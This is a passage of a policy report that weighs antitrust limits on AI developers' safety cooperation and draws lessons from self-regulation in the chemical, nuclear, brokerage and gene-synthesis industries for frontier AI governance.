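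In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had agreed not to compete on quality, which the Commission treated as a cartel even though they hadn't fixed prices. It had no objection to other parts of their cooperation, such as standardizing the shape of the tank's filler opening.

AI developers could do something similar in a working group on testing. Suppose each spends three weeks testing a model for biological risk, and one is considering six. If the others persuade it to stay at three so that they don't look careless, they have turned a minimum into a maximum. Roger Alford, a law professor and former Justice Department official, warns that an agreement not to adopt safety measures could expose developers to a charge of "quality-fixing", as Clubic reports. A code is therefore better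 for safety and less legally risky if it clearly leaves every member free to do more.

The competitor clauses in current safety frameworks are not agreements of this kind, because each company wrote its own. They would start to look like such an agreement if Google and OpenAI privately assured each other that neither would adopt a safeguard unless the other did.

American enforcers have also investigated companies for agreeing to strict standards. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California on tighter emissions limits than the federal government wanted. It closed the inquiry a few months later without bringing a case. But the episode gives AI companies' lawyers reason to worry that officials who dislike a code's aims might investigate the companies that adopt it.

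### How much of the weakness the law explains

Antitrust law is a good explanation for why AI developers have not agreed to cap capabilities or set a joint timetable for releases. A careful lawyer would advise against both, even if the client sincerely wanted them. Antitrust law may also explain why industry bodies avoid strong sanctions. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of scrutiny can deter even clearly beneficial joint testing and information-sharing, so the law probably deters somewhat more than courts would forbid.

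Antitrust law doesn't explain most of the other weaknesses. No antitrust rule stopped Mistral AI or Zhipu AI from publishing the framework it had promised, or made companies write "may consider" instead of "will". Each signatory of the White House accord could give its auditor the right to criticise its tests and publish the results, without asking a competitor. The signatories could probably also lawfully agree on common qualifications for auditors, as long as they didn't use them to exclude rivals.

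The existing codes are therefore weak more because developers are unwilling to commit to stronger ones than because of the law, but the law does block the agreement that would matter most in a race. Developers could show how much the law restricts them by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter on a detailed plan with shared tests and an independent auditor. If the department refused, they would have much better evidence that they need Congress to act.

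## What made self-regulation work or fail in other industries

Other industries have had to obey the same antitrust law as AI developers, and a few still built bodies that could end a manager's career or put a firm out of business. Of the four cases here, only the chemical industry has a good comparison group, because many chemical firms never adopted its code. The other three cases show more about how enforcement works than about how much difference it makes.

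### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 by requiring all its members to adopt a code called Responsible Care. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

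Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

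Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They estimated how much toxic pollution a plant of a given size and type would normally release, counting the most poisonous chemicals most heavily, and compared this with what the plant reported to the government. They found that:

- members polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same line of business, and also tended to work in dirtier lines of business;
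- members improved more slowly than non-members;
- the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms.

The last result is weak evidence, because it depends on firms that joined or left during the study, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could report large reductions and still lag behind the industry.

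King and Lenox showed that a code without sanctions can have worse members than the industry average, but not that it drives careful companies out. Adverse selection could explain why members polluted more, since a dirty company has more lawsuits and inspections to fear and so gains more from membership. But every member of the trade association had to adopt the code in 1989, and many had presumably joined for other reasons. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than other companies, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

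Slow improvement among Responsible Care members doesn't prove that the code caused it, since companies with plants that were hard to clean up may have joined to get help. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to isolate the code's effect using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the method. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more likely to join. That pressure should have no direct effect on a Dow plant in Louisiana, so if pollution there changes too, membership is the likely reason.

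They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. The method would mislead if a company such as Dow used what it learned at its New Jersey plants to cut pollution at its Louisiana plants. In the earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, they found no reduction on average and increases of 7–9% in several versions of the test. It is therefore fairly clear that the code didn't reduce pollution, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

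A code could increase pollution by making outsiders less suspicious of its members. King and Lenox found that non-members began improving faster after 1990 while members kept improving at their old pace, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to companies outside the programme.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

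The most likely reason for the difference is who bears the harm. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its staff and gets into the news, whereas neighbours breathe most of the pollution and may never know where it came from. Companies therefore had more reason of their own to use the code's advice on accidents than to spend money on emissions. AI developers have similarly uneven incentives.

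The industry later brought in outside checks. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it replied to Lenox that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added outside verification for security. Outside certification of the whole programme became compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years, though accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement might not show up.

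These results are a warning for the White House accord. A certifier of a management system mainly checks whether a company has procedures and follows them, so a chemical company could pass without reducing its toxic emissions. The accord's test of whether controls are "operating as intended" is similar.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nine months later the American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of INPO, describes it as a surprising success. The title refers to the operators' position after the accident, when one badly run plant could ruin the business of all the others. Operators also hoped to avoid stricter government regulation, according to StoneTurn, a consultancy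 that drew on Rees's book for a 2011 review of nuclear safety.

In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for oil companies and described its inspections. About 20 inspectors spend two weeks at each site every two years, after studying the site's data for two weeks. A third of them are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other operators for that one inspection. They watch plant staff handle simulated emergencies and look at how managers respond to problems. INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, and it matched industry salaries so that its inspectors knew as much as the people they inspected.

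Each site gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives (26 in 2011) in a private room and reads out every grade. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 has to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. Rees calls this "management by embarrassment". It works partly because the other executives have the expertise to judge the explanation and good reason to fear an accident at the plant.

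The operators' mutual insurer can also see the grades, and it charges poorly rated plants more. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, stresses another financial link. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all operators contribute if damages from an accident at one plant exceed that plant's own insurance, so they partly insure each other.

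INPO's best-known success was at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors found widespread safety problems from 1984 onwards, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and more sharply worded letters, but management did not do enough. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ordered the plant to close. When the company submitted a reopening plan, an INPO panel condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure alone had failed for more than two years, but it succeeded once the regulator had closed the plant and INPO could influence when it reopened.

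Not everyone thinks the regulator was so formidable. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987, the same year the NRC closed Peach Bottom, that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The complaint and the closure are compatible, because companies can still fear a regulator that seldom acts if it can shut a plant. But this also means that INPO's record doesn't prove that light regulation is enough.

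INPO keeps its grades from the public so that plant staff will speak freely, and it won a nine-year legal battle over this in 1993. A 1985 review by industry leaders recommended naming the best and worst plants. According to StoneTurn, that was the only one of its recommendations that the industry rejected. The secrecy is less of a problem because the NRC can see the assessments at each plant. Without such a regulator, the public would have to take the operators' word that embarrassment was working.

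Emergency reactor shutdowns fell significantly over INPO's first 30 years, but it is hard to say how much of the drop INPO caused. Every operator joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO also didn't prevent a near disaster in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where corrosion had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel.

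The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, operated under two forms of self-regulation, which allows a rough comparison. INPO, the nuclear industry's own oversight body, inspected its reactors. Its coal ash came under a voluntary plan written by the power industry, and the federal environmental regulator had stepped back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam at one of its coal plants gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. One accident proves little, but careless owners alone don't explain the failure with coal ash, because the reactors had the same owner.

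### FINRA and the brokers who have to belong

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to model their standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA's powers depend on federal law, which makes it an example of co-regulation. Firms that trade securities for the public generally have to join, and a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do this business. A developer expelled from the Frontier Model Forum could still sell its models.

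FINRA can also impose smaller penalties. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million for misleading customers and for technical failures, and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million more. The fine was about 6% of Robinhood's 2020 revenue.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises FINRA in three ways:

1. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules, usually after inviting public comment.
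2. It inspects FINRA's own work.
3. It hears appeals from firms and brokers that FINRA has punished, and they can then go to a federal court.

This supervision can also protect a self-regulator from antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that some restrictive rules of FINRA's predecessor were immune because Congress had put the SEC in charge of them. An AI standards body founded by three rivals would have no such protection unless Congress gave it a similar supervisor.

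From 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks opt into a programme under which they assessed many of their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated their exposure to a fall in house prices. The oil spill commission cites the programme as an example of the danger of self-policing without strong government oversight.

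Compulsory membership hasn't stopped misconduct by brokers, however. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA also received warnings about the financier Allen Stanford several years before his $7 billion fraud collapsed in 2009. There are no comparable firms outside FINRA, so nobody can say how much misconduct it prevents.

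### DNA suppliers outside the consortium

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. In 2006 a reporter from The Guardian ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a flat in London. Three years later, five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Their founding announcement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, says the five had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

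Members check both the DNA and the customer. Software compares each ordered sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a close match, staff ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. They may fill an order from a university laboratory that studies the pathogen, but should refuse one from an unknown buyer with a home address.

The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (EBRC, 2022). A company has to show that it can screen orders when it joins, but nobody has to test it again. Testing is also difficult. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, which describes a consortium working group's attempt to build a common test, explains that the range of biological risks is very wide and that definitions of a risky sequence are ambiguous. AI companies have the same difficulty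 agreeing on what counts as dangerous help with a weapon.

The consortium's main problem is the suppliers that don't join. Screening costs money and delays orders, so an outsider can be cheaper and quicker. Members nevertheless had about 80% of capacity, according to an undated consortium statement in SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy*. If members caught 95% of the dangerous orders they received, and criminals chose suppliers at random in proportion to capacity, the consortium would stop 76% of dangerous orders. But criminals who know which companies don't screen will order from those, so the consortium won't stop them.

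Members' screening may be weaker than the example implies. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. With so many failures, membership can't have done much to stop a buyer who knew how to disguise an order.

Governments can influence companies outside a self-regulation scheme through their customers. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, though President Trump ordered a revision of the policy in 2025. Such a rule gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but it doesn't apply to buyers who spend their own money.

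### The conditions for effective self-regulation

King lists some features of effective programmes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. Their members face pressure from campaigners or a possible law, an impartial party judges compliance, and members have a forum for revising the rules. The four cases support the first two features, but Responsible Care shows that an impartial check can achieve little if it examines procedures instead of results. Peach Bottom also shows that the government may have to carry out its threat to act.

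Together the cases suggest five conditions. The table sets AI in December 2026 against each of them.

| Condition | Clearest case | Frontier AI | Source for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can see a breach | INPO's inspectors visit every plant | Partly met: six outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, but most companies have nothing comparable on public record | Reuters |
| A penalty hurts | FINRA can stop a firm from trading for the public | Not met by the White House accord, which contains no penalty | National Law Review |
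| A regulator is ready to step in | The NRC closed Peach Bottom | Met on paper in Europe, where the Commission can restrict a model; federal legislation in the United States has largely stalled | EU AI Act; Stanton |
| An accident at one firm damages all | Three Mile Island | Partly met: the Hugging Face attack led to bills in Congress, but Meta released a new model within a month | Common Dreams; Hindustan Times |
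| Nobody gains by staying outside | Brokers have to join FINRA | Not met: Google and Meta had not signed the Paris call when it was announced | BetaKit |

The threat of a shared disaster gives companies a reason to found a serious self-regulatory body, but the chemical industry had that reason after Bhopal and its Responsible Care program still had no sanctions. King and Lenox point out that better publicity could ease the companies' fears, because the companies were protecting the industry's reputation more than the air and water.

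The AI industry's self-regulation is strongest on visibility, which has improved quickly since September. Penalties and the handling of outsiders are its weakest areas, and neither is likely to improve without a government. FINRA and INPO both relied on the state for their strongest sanction, though INPO's insurance arrangement shows that companies can create a fairly severe one themselves.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

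INPO is the most encouraging case, but nuclear operators did not compete for the same customers. In the 1980s each American utility generally sold electricity in its own territory at prices approved by the state. When Peach Bottom closed, its owner had to buy power elsewhere, but its customers couldn't switch to a safer or faster rival. INPO had to overcome laziness, ignorance and the cost of repairs, but not a race between operators. An AI developer that moves fast can take a careful rival's place in the market, which a nuclear operator could hardly do.

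The lack of competition between utilities also made inspection easier. An engineer from one utility could spend two weeks in another's control room and bring back any useful practices. A Google engineer who did the same at OpenAI would see research worth billions of dollars to Google, so AI companies use outside evaluators rather than each other's engineers.

Later events complicate this explanation. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of American reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. The economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety did not get worse after the sales, and by some measures improved. INPO therefore seems able to work under ordinary competition. But a reactor earns money only while it is running, so a competitive owner has a strong reason to avoid faults that force a shutdown. The owner also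 can't capture the whole market by starting up a month before a competitor, whereas some AI developers hope to do so or fear that a rival will.

Oil drilling may be a closer match for AI than nuclear power. The oil spill commission thought an INPO for oil was worth trying, but it listed several obstacles that also apply to AI: the companies were varied, their technology kept changing, they worried about revealing secrets to competitors, and they wanted assurance that joint safety work wouldn't lead to antitrust claims. Nuclear inspectors could apply one plant's lessons to another because there were only a few reactor designs and these changed slowly, whereas a lesson about one AI model may be out of date by the time an inspector has recorded it.

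Outsiders can measure more about chemical companies than about AI developers. American law required chemical plants to report how much of each listed chemical they released, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. Without those reports, the main evidence on the program would have been its members' own assessments, signed by their chief executives. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers have no similar public record of near misses or failed safety tests that covers both companies that have signed a code and those that haven't.
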